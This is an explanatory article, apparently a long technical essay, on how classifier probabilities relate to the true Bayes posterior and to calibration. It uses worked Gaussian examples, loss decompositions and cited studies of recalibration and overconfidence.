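# Do neural classifiers' predicted probabilities match the Bayes-optimal posterior, and what does a mismatch say about calibration?

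## The true posterior, calibration and why a classifier might be expected to match

A probabilistic classifier is a program that takes a description of a case and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. The case might be an email and the classes "spam" and "not spam", or a medical scan and two possible diagnoses. Most such classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable parameters. Training adjusts these parameters using cases whose classes people have already recorded.

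Suppose a classifier gives an email a 0.93 probability of being spam. One way to check that number is to collect all the emails that received 0.93 and count how many were spam. Another is to compare it with the probability that this particular email is spam, given everything in it and the process that produces emails and their labels. Statisticians call that probability the true posterior, or the Bayes-optimal posterior, because no rule that uses the same input can predict better on average. "Calibration" means agreement with the observed frequency, which, as *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) points out, readers easily confuse with agreement with the true posterior. Researchers can't compute the true posterior for real emails, but they can for data they generate themselves, and since about 1990 some have trained networks on such data to see how close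 the predictions come.

### Softmax and cross-entropy

The last layer of a classification network produces one unrestricted number per class, a logit. Probabilities have to be positive and add up to one, so the usual conversion takes the exponential of each logit z and divides by the total:

s_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Bridle proposed the name in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks* because the function is a smooth version of picking the largest value. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, which equals the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, while 0.99 has 4.6 and 0.999 has 6.9, so the log-odds scale separates predictions that nearly overlap in a plot of probabilities.

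Training also needs a penalty for bad predictions. The standard one is the cross-entropy loss, or log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over the training cases in many small steps.

Training on bare class names can produce meaningful probabilities because of the slope of the loss. Bridle showed that, with a softmax output, the slope with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. If the same input appears many times, 70% of the time with the label class 2 and otherwise class 1, the model might currently predict 0.6 for class 2. Each class 2 label then pushes the class 2 logit up with strength 0.4, and each class 1 label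 pushes it down with strength 0.6. The average push is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.1, upwards. The pushes cancel only when the prediction reaches 0.7.

### The true posterior

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a class once one has seen the input x:

P(class | x) = p(x | class) × P(class) / p(x)

Here p(x | class) is how often the class produces inputs like x (the likelihood), P(class) is how common the class is overall (the prior), and p(x) is how common such inputs are across all classes. Q stands for this true posterior and S for the model's prediction, also called its score, as in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification* (Kull and Flach, 2015).

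A small example has a complete answer. There are two equally common classes and the input is a single number. Class 1 produces numbers from a normal distribution centred at 0, class 2 from a normal distribution centred at 3, and both distributions have variance 1. The equal priors cancel, and so do the constants in front of the two bell curves, which leaves

P(class 2 | x) = 1 / (1 + p(x | class 1)/p(x | class 2))

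The ratio of the two likelihoods is exp(−x²/2 + (x−3)²/2), which simplifies to exp(4.5 − 3x). So

P(class 2 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(4.5 − 3x))

At x = 1.5, halfway between the centres, the true posterior is exactly 0.5. It is 0.82 at x = 2, 0.989 at x = 3, and 0.9994 at x = 4. The log-odds are a straight line, 3x − 4.5. Even someone who knows this formula and always picks the more likely class will be wrong about 6.7% of the time, because the bell curves overlap.

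The true posterior depends on what the input discloses as well as on the world it describes. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with short memos about simulated worlds. One memo describes a healthcare company with strong cash flow and limited access to refinancing in a contracting economy, and the exact probability that the company defaults within a year, given the memo, is 0.123. The outcome is a deterministic function of the simulation's underlying factors, so it is uncertain only because the memo leaves some of them out. A memo that disclosed more would have a different true posterior, so a classifier that reads only the shorter memo should be judged against the posterior for that memo.

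### Why the loss is lowest at the true posterior

Take one input x with true posterior Q = (q_1, …, q_K), and let the model predict S = (s_1, …, s_K). Class j occurs with probability q_j and then costs −log s_j, so the expected loss at this input (the average over many draws of the label) is −Σ q_j log s_j. Adding and subtracting Σ q_j log q_j splits it in two:

−Σ q_j log s_j = −Σ q_j log q_j + Σ q_j log(q_j/s_j)

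The first term on the right is the entropy of the true posterior, which measures how uncertain the class is given the input. Training cannot change this term because it does not contain S. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true posterior to the prediction.

The divergence is never negative. For any positive number t, log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Putting t = s_j/q_j gives Σ q_j log(s_j/q_j) ≤ Σ s_j − Σ q_j = 0, and reversing the sign gives the claim. Equality requires s_j = q_j for every class. The expected loss at x therefore has a single minimum, at S = Q, and averaging over all inputs preserves the result:

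expected cross-entropy = average entropy of Q + average KL divergence from Q to S

If the true posterior for class 2 is 0.7, predicting 0.7 gives an average log loss of 0.611. Predicting 0.9 gives 0.765, and the excess of 0.154 is the KL divergence between the true posterior and the prediction. Kull and Flach call the average loss at the true posterior irreducible loss and the average excess epistemic loss. They prove the same kind of split for every proper scoring rule, meaning any loss whose expected value is lowest at the true probabilities. For squared error, which is also a proper scoring rule, the excess is the mean squared difference between S and Q.

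*How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network* (Xie, 2024) sets out the argument for softmax outputs and stresses that, in practice, the person training the model never needs to know Q. Averaging −log s over labels drawn by the process gives the same expected loss as averaging over Q, so enough labelled cases can replace the formula.

### The conditions, and the work of 1991

The usual reference for this result is Richard and Lippmann (1991), *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*. They credited Duda and Hart (1973) with the two-class squared-error case and Hampshire and Perlmutter (1990) with a proof for cross-entropy, and they listed half a dozen other derivations from 1989 to 1991. They contributed two short general proofs and simulations that compared network outputs with posteriors they could calculate. They also argued that outputs away from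 0 and 1 may simply mean that the classes overlap, whereas practitioners at the time often treated such outputs as a sign that a network needed more training.

The proof applies at the minimum of the expected loss over the whole population, which amounts to having unlimited data. A trained network may not reach that minimum, partly because a real training set is finite and usually contains each input once, with one label. On such a set, a flexible network can keep lowering its loss by pushing the probability of every recorded label towards 1. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observe this in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* for networks that already classify nearly all their training cases correctly.

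The model must also be flexible enough to express Q. For the two normal distributions above, a single weight of 3 and a constant of −4.5 reproduce the posterior exactly. Bridle noted that the posterior for two normal classes with the same covariance is always a logistic function of a weighted sum of the inputs. If one class has a wider spread than the other, the log-odds form a curve instead of a line, and a model limited to linear log-odds will miss Q however much data it is trained on.

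The optimization also has to succeed, which is not guaranteed for networks with many parameters. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) note in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that practitioners minimize the loss only approximately, and over restricted families of functions that are unlikely to contain the true probabilities.

Richard and Lippmann also require the classes to be as common in the training data as they are in use. Suppose we train a model on the normal example with equal classes but apply it where only one case in ten belongs to class 2. The correct log-odds for class 2 are then lower by log 9, about 2.2, at every input, and the true posterior at x = 2 is 0.33 instead of 0.82. One can correct the outputs without retraining by dividing each by its class's share of the training data, multiplying by the class's share in use, and rescaling so that the results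 add up to one.

Their simulations used one continuous input and two problems: three classes with unit-variance normal distributions, and two classes that were each a mixture of two normals. With 4,000 training cases per class, three different types of network produced curves close to the calculated posteriors, although the squared-error loss they used did not force the outputs to add up to one. The fit was best where inputs were common and worst where they were rare, which makes sense, since errors at rare inputs hardly affect the average loss. It deteriorated when they cut the data to 1,000 cases per class, and again when they cut the hidden layer of a network from 24 units to 4. They also expected that cross-entropy might do better near 0 and 1, because it weights errors there more heavily than squared error does. It did not. The evidence consists of plotted curves on one-dimensional problems,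 so it establishes that close agreement can happen and says little about how often it happens with images or text. (Later training runs on the normal example with centres at 0 and 3 come up with the other experiments on simple data.)

### Calibration and its measurement

The standard definition of calibration looks at groups of cases. A two-class model is calibrated if, among all cases to which it gives probability s, a fraction s turn out positive, and this holds for every s that it outputs:

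P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

Y is the outcome, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The left-hand side is the recalibrated score C, which is the actual frequency of positive outcomes among cases with the same prediction. A model is calibrated when C = S.

A model is overconfident when its predictions are further from one half than the observed frequencies, for instance if only 75% of the cases predicted at 0.9 turn out positive. It is underconfident when its predictions are closer to one half than the observed frequencies, for instance if 85% of the cases predicted at 0.7 turn out positive. The same model can be overconfident in one range and underconfident in another.

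Weather forecasters checked their forecasts this way long before machine learning. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces Hallenbeck's 1920 table, which sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten groups by stated probability. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%. A reliability diagram plots such a table, with the prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. An underconfident model's points rise more steeply than the diagonal, because cases with low predictions turn out positive even less often than predicted and cases with high predictions even more often. An overconfident model's points rise less steeply than the diagonal.

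A reliability diagram does not show how many predictions each point represents. Guo and colleagues therefore draw a confidence histogram alongside it, which counts the predictions in each range. Their "confidence" is the probability assigned to the predicted class, so with two classes it never falls below one half. A histogram of the probability of one fixed class, running from 0 to 1, serves the same purpose and also shows the two extremes separately.

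Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the reliability diagram into one number. Its ideal form, as Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, define it, is the average absolute difference between C and S. Exact predictions seldom repeat, so in practice one sorts the cases into bins of similar predictions, takes the gap in each bin between the mean prediction and the outcome frequency, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to the number of cases. An example from Silva Filho and colleagues has 30 cases, 10 of them positive, and five bins:

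| Prediction | Cases | Mean prediction | Positives | Frequency | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.2 | 11 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| over 0.2 to 0.4 | 7 | 0.35 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| over 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| over 0.6 to 0.8 | 7 | 0.77 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| over 0.8 to 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The weighted average is (11 × 0.08 + 7 × 0.08 + 3 × 0.23 + 7 × 0.49 + 2 × 0.05) / 30, or about 0.19. More than half of it comes from the seven cases in the fourth bin.

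The ECE depends on the bins. The same 30 predictions give an ECE of 0.15 with two equal-width bins and 0.23 with ten. Wide bins let errors in opposite directions cancel, and narrow bins hold so few cases that chance alone creates gaps. If a bin holds seven cases that each have a true probability of 0.5, the observed frequency cannot be exactly 0.5, so even a perfectly calibrated model shows a gap of at least 0.07 in that bin. An ECE is hard to interpret without its bin scheme and sample size.

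With more than two classes, "calibrated" can refer to several different requirements. Silva Filho and colleagues distinguish confidence calibration, which checks only the probability of the top class, from classwise calibration, which checks each class's probability separately, and multiclass calibration, which checks the entire list of probabilities at once. The ECE that Guo and colleagues popularized measures only confidence calibration. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) illustrates what it misses with two models that, given the same picture, assign the same top probability to "no creature" but divide the remainder differently between "person" and "animal". The top-class ECE does not distinguish between the two outputs, though the difference may matter for a self-driving car.

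### Three comparisons

Studies of predicted probabilities make three different comparisons, and much of the difficulty in reading them comes from running the three together.

The frequency comparison is between S and C, the rate at which the outcome occurred among cases with similar predictions. Reliability diagrams and ECE both make this comparison. It requires one label per test case, which almost every test set has.

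The input-by-input comparison checks S against Q for each case. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) calls agreement between S and Q on the predicted class "pointwise calibration", which shows how easily matching the posterior is confused with calibration. The natural measure of mismatch is the average KL divergence, because it equals the log loss that the model could still avoid. One memo in Dai and colleagues describes a paper under peer review whose true probability of acceptance is 0.860. A model that predicts 0.70 has a KL divergence of 0.07 on that memo, and one can compute this figure without drawing an outcome.

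The histogram comparison is between the distributions of S and Q over the whole test set. In the normal example, the true posterior is above 0.99 or below 0.01 for about 49% of inputs. If a trained network gave such extreme predictions for only 30% of inputs, the two histograms would visibly differ at their ends. The histograms don't show which prediction went with which input.

Ordinary test data permit only the first of these. A photograph or a patient record normally comes with one label, and nobody can tell from one label whether its probability was 0.6 or 0.99. More generally, as Gopalan and Hu note, the labels are the only access anyone has to the Bayes-optimal predictor. A histogram of a model's predictions can be drawn even without labels, but there is no histogram of true posteriors to compare it with.

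Log loss on a test set also doesn't reveal how far a model is from the true posterior, because it estimates the sum of the irreducible loss and the KL divergence, and on real data both are unknown. An average loss of 0.3 could come from a perfect model of a noisy task or from a poor model of a task with almost no noise. When two models are compared on the same task, the irreducible loss cancels, so the difference in their log losses estimates the difference in their average KL divergences. This can show which model is closer to the true posterior by that measure, but not how far away either of them is.

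## What probability theory says about the spread of predictions

A perfectly calibrated model can make fewer extreme predictions than the true posterior would, because a calibrated prediction is an average of true posteriors, and averages vary less than the numbers that go into them. A network that makes extreme predictions for 30% of inputs in the normal example, instead of 49%, may therefore be underconfident or perfectly calibrated.

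### Calibrated predictions are averages

Take all the cases to which a model gives the same prediction. Their true posteriors may differ, and the expected share of positives among them is the average of those posteriors. The recalibrated score C is therefore

C = P(Y = 1 | S) = E[Q | S]

This holds for any model whose predictions depend only on the input, perhaps together with randomness that has nothing to do with the outcome. If the model is calibrated, C equals S, and so

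S = E[Q | S]

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give a medical example in *Beyond calibration*. A calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of patients, and 60% of them have cancer. The group might still contain one subgroup in which every patient has cancer and another in which only 20% do. If the subgroups are the same size, the average risk is 0.6, but each patient's true risk is either 1 or 0.2.

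The effect on the spread follows in two steps. Write Q as S + (Q − S). Among cases with the same prediction, the difference Q − S averages zero, so it is uncorrelated with S and the variances add up. Rearranged, this gives

Var(S) = Var(Q) − E[Var(Q | S)]

The last term is the average variance of the true posterior among cases that share a prediction. It cannot be negative, so the variance of a calibrated model's predictions never exceeds that of the true posterior. It is smaller whenever the model gives the same prediction to inputs with different posteriors. A model that ignores its input and always predicts the overall frequency of the outcome, which *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) calls the naive classifier, is perfectly calibrated even though its predictions have zero variance.

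For a calibrated model, E[Var(Q | S)] is also the mean squared difference between S and Q. When the true posterior is known, the shortfall in variance therefore measures how far a calibrated model's prediction is, on average, from the posterior for the same input. If there is no shortfall, S equals Q for practically every input. Calibration and a matching histogram are therefore much more informative together than either is alone. A model whose predictions vary more than the true posterior cannot be calibrated.

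A classifier can be calibrated and have the highest possible accuracy even though its prediction differs from the true posterior at every input. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct one that predicts only 0.2 or 0.7. The true posterior averages 0.2 over the inputs in the first group and 0.7 over those in the second, so the classifier is calibrated. Within each group, the posterior varies and never equals the prediction, but it stays on the same side of one half, so the classifier always picks the more likely class and no other rule can be more accurate.

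### Refinement and Blackwell's ordering

Variance is only one measure of spread. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) proposes a more demanding comparison, using weather forecasters as an example. A calibrated forecaster A is "at least as refined" as a calibrated forecaster B if someone who sees only A's forecasts could imitate B's by adding randomness. *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) compares this to passing A's predictions through a noisy channel. The imitation must have the same statistical properties as B's forecasts, but it doesn't have to match them on any particular day.

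Consider an example with probabilities from QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and A forecasts either 0.8 or 0.2, equally often and always calibrated. B forecasts 0.6 or 0.4. We can imitate B by taking A's forecast each day, switching to the opposite side with probability one third, and announcing 0.6 for the wet side or 0.4 for the dry side. The chance of rain on a day with a 0.6 announcement is then 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the announcement is calibrated. Nobody can turn B's forecasts into A's, because adding randomness cannot supply information that B lacks.

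DeGroot and Fienberg took the idea from David Blackwell, who in the early 1950s worked out when one statistical experiment is more informative than another. They showed that for calibrated forecasters, refinement and Blackwell's ordering are the same. If A is at least as refined as B, anyone making a decision does at least as well with A's forecasts, whatever the decision and its payoffs. Mathematically, this comparison is the convex order, which means that for every convex function g (one that curves upwards, such as the square), the average of g over A's predictions is at least as large as the average over B's. Squared distance from the mean is one such function, so a more refined forecaster has the larger variance. But a forecaster with larger variance is not always more refined, as Krüger and Ziegel (2018) point out in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*.

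The true posterior conditions on the whole input, so it is at least as refined as any calibrated prediction computed from that input. The variance inequality above is one consequence of this.

Of two imperfect models, neither may be better under every loss. Suppose again that half of all cases are positive. One calibrated model predicts 0 for 7% of cases, 1 for another 7%, and 0.5 for the rest. A second calibrated model predicts 0.3 for half the cases and 0.7 for the other half. Only the first model makes extreme predictions, 14% of the time, yet the second model's predictions have the larger variance (0.040 against 0.035). The second model has the lower squared error (0.210 against 0.215), but the first has the lower log loss (0.596 against 0.611). The first model is more useful for a decision that is worthwhile only near certainty, and the second for one that depends on whether the probability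 is somewhat above or below one half. Having no model that is best for every purpose seems to be normal. Delong and Wüthrich (2026) note in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* that the condition for one calibrated predictor to beat another under every suitable loss is very rarely met in practice.

All of this applies to calibrated predictions. Krüger and Ziegel warn that an uncalibrated forecast may vary more simply because its variation is erratic. For this reason, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), which studies people's probability judgments before and after they work with an AI system, recalibrates each person's judgments and then compares their spread.

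### Counting predictions above a threshold

The ordering need not hold for the share of predictions beyond a given threshold. Suppose the true posterior is 0.8 for half the cases and 1.0 for the other half, and a model always predicts 0.9. The model is calibrated and its predictions have no spread, but all of them exceed 0.85, while only half of the true posteriors do.

The convex order's guarantee applies to the average excess over a threshold, counting cases below it as zero. In this example, the model's predictions exceed 0.85 more often than the true posteriors do, but by less. The average excess is 0.05 for the model and 0.075 for the true posterior, because half the posteriors exceed the threshold by 0.15.

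The same can happen at the threshold for extreme predictions. Suppose the true posterior is equally often 0.985 and 0.999. A calibrated model that cannot distinguish the two cases predicts 0.992 every time, so all of its predictions are extreme but only half of the posteriors are. A surplus of extreme predictions therefore does not prove overconfidence either.

This effect is limited. When a calibrated model predicts more than 0.99, the true probability of the negative class averages less than 0.01 over those cases. Fewer than one in ten of them can have a true posterior of 0.9 or less, because otherwise the average would be at least 0.01. A calibrated model can therefore predict just over 0.99 for many cases whose true posterior is just under 0.99, but for very few whose true posterior is in the middle of the range.

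### The three parts of the expected loss

The average excess loss over the true posterior has two sources: the model may state the wrong number for a group of cases, and it may fail to distinguish cases within the group. The algebra separates them cleanly. The KL divergence from Q to S at one input can pass through the recalibrated score, whose entries for the different classes are c_1, …, c_K:

Σ q_j log(q_j/s_j) = Σ q_j log(q_j/c_j) + Σ q_j log(c_j/s_j)

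Among cases with the same prediction, c_j and s_j are constants and q_j averages c_j. Averaged over those cases, the last sum becomes Σ c_j log(c_j/s_j), which is the KL divergence from C to S. Adding the entropy of Q gives the whole expected log loss:

expected log loss = average KL from C to S + average KL from Q to C + average entropy of Q

The first part is miscalibration, the second is grouping loss and the third is irreducible loss. For squared error with two classes, the same steps give

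E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

and the middle term equals E[Var(Q | S)], the amount by which the variance of C falls short of that of Q. Kull and Flach already had the grouping term in 2015. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive the three-part split for every proper loss from a single argument about nested levels of information: the prediction contains some of the information in the input, and each step from less information to more reduces the loss by a definite amount.

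Their example is a model that ignores an input with two equally common values. The true posterior is 0.9 for one value and 0.1 for the other, but the model always predicts 0.5. Half of all cases are positive, so C = S, the miscalibration is zero, and a reliability diagram would show no problem. For squared error, the grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16 and the irreducible loss is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, for a total of 0.25. For log loss, the grouping loss is 0.368 and the irreducible loss is 0.325, for a total of 0.693. In both cases, a model that used the input could avoid more than half of the loss.

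Usually the error has all three parts. In a small worked example by Silva Filho and colleagues, the squared error summed over the classes is 0.71. Miscalibration accounts for 0.19 and irreducible loss for 0.45, which leaves 0.07 for grouping loss.

Papers on this subject define their terms differently. DeGroot and Fienberg split a forecaster's score into only two parts, calibration and refinement, and Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended their result from two outcomes to any finite number. In this split, "refinement loss" is the sum of grouping loss and irreducible loss, so a large value may only mean that the task is noisy. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, uses "calibration loss" for the entire mean squared distance between S and Q, so a model with C = S can still have a large calibration loss.

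### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration replaces each prediction S with a function of S fitted on held-out cases. The best such function is C, which removes the miscalibration but leaves the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. Recalibration cannot reduce the grouping loss because no function of S can separate two inputs that received the same S. To reduce that loss, the model has to use more of the information in the input. The irreducible loss falls only if the input becomes more informative.

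Charpentier and Fernandes Machado confirmed this on simulated data with two correlated inputs and a known posterior. They compared a model that used one input, a model that used both, and a version with coarsely rounded predictions. Recalibration nearly eliminated miscalibration in all three but hardly changed their grouping losses. Using both inputs lowered the grouping loss substantially, and rounding raised it.

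Recalibration can also do harm. If the fitted function maps different predictions to the same value, it merges groups that the model had separated, which raises the grouping loss. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) reports that existing calibration methods can improve calibration metrics while making refinement worse. Estimating C from a finite sample also introduces error. On a dataset of German credit applicants, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's recalibration lowered the log loss of a logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.55 but raised that of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, from 0.52 to 0.63.

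Calibration is also a poor guide to which of two models is more useful. In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) compare two rain forecasters. The first always gives a 50% chance of rain, which is the correct long-run frequency. The second forecasts 0% or 100% on 99 days out of 100 and is always right on those days. On the remaining days, the second forecasts 49% when the frequency is 51%, or the reverse. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is not, but the second is at least as good for every possible decision.

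### Four predictors for one problem

In the normal example, with classes centred at 0 and 3, four ways of making predictions show that calibration, accuracy and spread don't always change together. The first is the true posterior. The second halves the true posterior's log-odds, as an overly strong smoothing method might. The third and fourth use a blurred input x′, made by adding random noise with mean 0 and variance 1 to x. The third uses the correct posterior for x′, while the fourth applies the original formula to x′ without accounting for the noise.

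| Predictor | Log-odds | Accuracy | Extreme predictions | Variance of predictions | Calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True posterior | 3x − 4.5 | 93.3% | 48.9% | 0.201 | calibrated |
| Halved log-odds | 1.5x − 2.25 | 93.3% | 5.9% | 0.145 | underconfident |
| Correct posterior for the noisy input | 1.5x′ − 2.25 | 85.6% | 13.5% | 0.147 | calibrated |
| Original formula on the noisy input | 3x′ − 4.5 | 85.6% | 50.7% | 0.196 | overconfident |

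Accuracy depends on how many standard deviations separate each class centre from the boundary at 1.5, where all four formulas give a probability of one half. On the clean input, the distance is 1.5 standard deviations, so 93.3% of the normally distributed inputs fall on the correct side. Halving the log-odds does not move the boundary, so accuracy stays the same. The noise raises the variance within each class to 2 and the standard deviation to 1.41, so the boundary is only 1.06 standard deviations from each centre and accuracy falls to 85.6%.

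A prediction is extreme when its probability is above 0.99 or below 0.01, which means log-odds beyond ±4.595. The true posterior is extreme when x is above 3.03 or below −0.03. The classes are symmetric, so the percentages here are for class 2 only. In that class, 48.7% of inputs are above 3.03 and 0.1% are below −0.03, for a total of 48.9% (the difference is due to rounding). With halved log-odds, x has to exceed 4.56, which is more than one and a half standard deviations above the centre of class 2, and only 5.9% of inputs do. The correct posterior for noisy inputs has the same limits as the halved log-odds, but noisy inputs are more widely scattered, so 13.5% fall outside them. If the original formula is applied to noisy inputs, the limits stay at 3.03 and −0.03, and 49.1% of inputs are above the upper limit and 1.6% below the lower one, for a total of 50.7%.

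Whether a formula is calibrated depends on the inputs it is applied to. The likelihood ratio of two normal distributions with variance 2 is exp((3x′ − 4.5)/2), so the correct log-odds for the noisy input x′ are half of what the original formula gives. The halved predictor uses this same formula, 1.5 times the input minus 2.25, so it is underconfident on clean inputs and calibrated on noisy ones. Of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 0.9, 98.8% are positive when the inputs are clean and exactly 90% when they are noisy.

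The original formula is calibrated on clean inputs and overconfident on noisy ones. When it gives 0.99 for a noisy input, the log-odds are 4.595 but should be 2.30, so the prediction is correct with probability 0.909. When it gives 0.90, it is correct only 75% of the time. Its extreme predictions as a group pick the correct class in 96.8% of cases, because many of them lie well beyond 0.99, where the error is smaller.

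Krüger and Ziegel describe the same effect for forecasts of a continuous quantity. They add independent noise of variance σ² to a good forecast with variance 1 and find that the result must be divided by 1 + σ² to be calibrated. When σ² = 1, the divisor is again two.

The squared error of the four predictors, measured against the true posterior for the clean input, splits as follows:

| Predictor | Miscalibration | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Total |
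| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True posterior | 0 | 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0493 |
| Halved log-odds | 0.0081 | 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0574 |
| Correct posterior for the noisy input | 0 | 0.0537 | 0.0493 | 0.1030 |
| Original formula on the noisy input | 0.0075 | 0.0537 | 0.0493 | 0.1105 |

The grouping loss of 0.0537 equals the variance of the true posterior (0.201) minus that of the calibrated noisy predictor (0.147), as the variance identity requires. Whether this loss counts against the model depends on the input the model received. If the noise is part of the measurement and nobody could have removed it, the model should be judged against the posterior for x′. The calibrated noisy predictor matches that posterior exactly, so the 0.0537 is part of the irreducible loss. If the model received the clean x and lost the information through poor training, better training could have avoided the loss.

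### Reading a shortage of extreme predictions

The halved predictor and the calibrated noisy one both make far fewer extreme predictions than the true posterior, and their predictions have almost the same variance (0.145 and 0.147), but only the halved predictor is underconfident. A shortage of extreme predictions therefore does not establish underconfidence. *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration* (2026) makes the general point that a Bayes posterior based on a weak signal is exactly calibrated even though it stays far from 0 and 1, but adds that weak discrimination and miscalibration often occur together in imperfectly trained classifiers. A real network may well have both problems, so it makes sense to measure them separately.

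The two shortages need different remedies. Temperature scaling divides all log-odds by one number fitted on held-out data. For the halved predictor, the best number is one half, which doubles the log-odds and restores the true posterior exactly. Doubling the log-odds of the calibrated noisy predictor turns it into the original formula applied to noisy inputs. This raises its share of extreme predictions from 13.5% to 50.7%, very close to the true posterior's 48.9%, and brings its variance close as well. But it also raises the squared error from 0.1030 to 0.1105 and makes a calibrated model overconfident, so tuning a model until its histogram looks right can make it worse.

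A nearly matching histogram therefore doesn't show that a model is calibrated or that it is close to the posterior for individual inputs. In this example, the predictor whose histogram is closest to the true posterior's has the largest error of the three imperfect predictors.

*Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar conflict in trained models. The team simulated outcomes from a logistic formula with two inputs and trained decision trees on them. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups called leaves and gives one prediction per leaf. Every run used 10,000 cases each for training, choosing a tree and testing. The results below are averaged over 100 runs. "Calibration error" is the average gap between the prediction and a smoothed curve of observed frequencies. The last column is the KL divergence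 between the histograms of predictions and true posteriors.

| Tree | Average leaves | Mean squared distance from true posterior | Calibration error | Histogram divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest | 5 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 1.81 |
| Chosen for calibration | 10 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 1.26 |
| Chosen for distance from true posterior | 30 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.30 |
| Chosen for histogram | 97 | 0.008 | 0.029 | 0.09 |
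| Largest | 1,999 | 0.134 | 0.289 | 4.19 |

The smallest tree is about as well calibrated as any, although it can output only five values. The largest tree overfits badly, and the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of its predictions is 1.6 times as wide as that of the true posteriors.

Fernandes Machado and colleagues recommend choosing the model whose histogram of predictions best matches the distribution of true probabilities, when that distribution is known or can be guessed. They also write that a well-calibrated model's predictions have the same distribution as the underlying probabilities, which is true only if the model loses no information. A tree with a single leaf would be perfectly calibrated, as they mention, but its histogram would be a single spike. Their results give a reason for caution about the recommendation. The tree with the best-matching histogram had about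 twice the calibration error of the tree closest to the true posterior input by input, and more than twice the mean squared distance from the posterior.

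## Exact results for simple classifiers trained on limited data

Limited training data can have the same effect as a noisy input. Nobody can work out the true posterior exactly from a finite number of cases, and predictions made with the correct allowance for this uncertainty are calibrated but less spread out than the true posteriors. For some simple classifiers, theorists have calculated the size of this effect and how far ordinary training falls short of the best use of the same data.

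### When cases and inputs grow together

Textbook statistics usually holds the number of inputs d fixed while the number of training cases n grows, so the fitted weights converge to the true ones. The results below are for n and d growing together at a fixed ratio, such as ten cases per input. The error in each weight still shrinks, but the number of weights grows in proportion to n, so the total error does not disappear.

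In this setting, formulas can replace simulation. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and converts the score into a probability. If the inputs are normally distributed, the scores from the true and fitted weights have a joint normal distribution that depends only on the lengths of the two weight vectors and the angle between them. When n and d are large, the length and angle of the fitted weights hardly vary from one training set to the next, so one can find them by solving a few equations. The lengths and angle then determine the classifier's accuracy, its calibration, the histogram of its predictions, and their distance from the true posterior.

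These results are about linear classifiers, which researchers study partly as models of what neural networks may do. The last layer of a network is a linear classifier, but the earlier layers learn the features it uses, and those features may not be normally distributed. The formulas show which effects arise even in the simplest case, but don't predict how large those effects will be in a deep network.

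### Why logistic regression is overconfident

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, analysed logistic regression under seemingly ideal conditions. The true log-odds are a weighted sum of the inputs, which is the form logistic regression fits, and there are many more training cases than weights. They proved that without regularization (a penalty on large weights) the fitted model is still overconfident at every prediction above one half and, by symmetry, at every prediction below it. The calibration error is of order d/n, where d is the number of weights and n the number of training cases, so doubling a large training set roughly halves the error.

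Their formula shows where the error comes from. Take all the inputs to which the fitted model gives log-odds L, and let θ be the angle between the true and fitted weights. The true log-odds of these inputs are normally distributed, with

mean = L × (length of true weights × cos θ) / (length of fitted weights)

standard deviation = length of true weights × sin θ

Suppose the true weights have length 1 and there are 100 training cases per input. To a first approximation, the fitted weights are about 3% too long and point about 12 degrees away from the true ones. A prediction of 0.9 corresponds to log-odds of 2.20, but the true log-odds of cases that receive this prediction average 2.08, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The outcome occurs in 88.7% of these cases.

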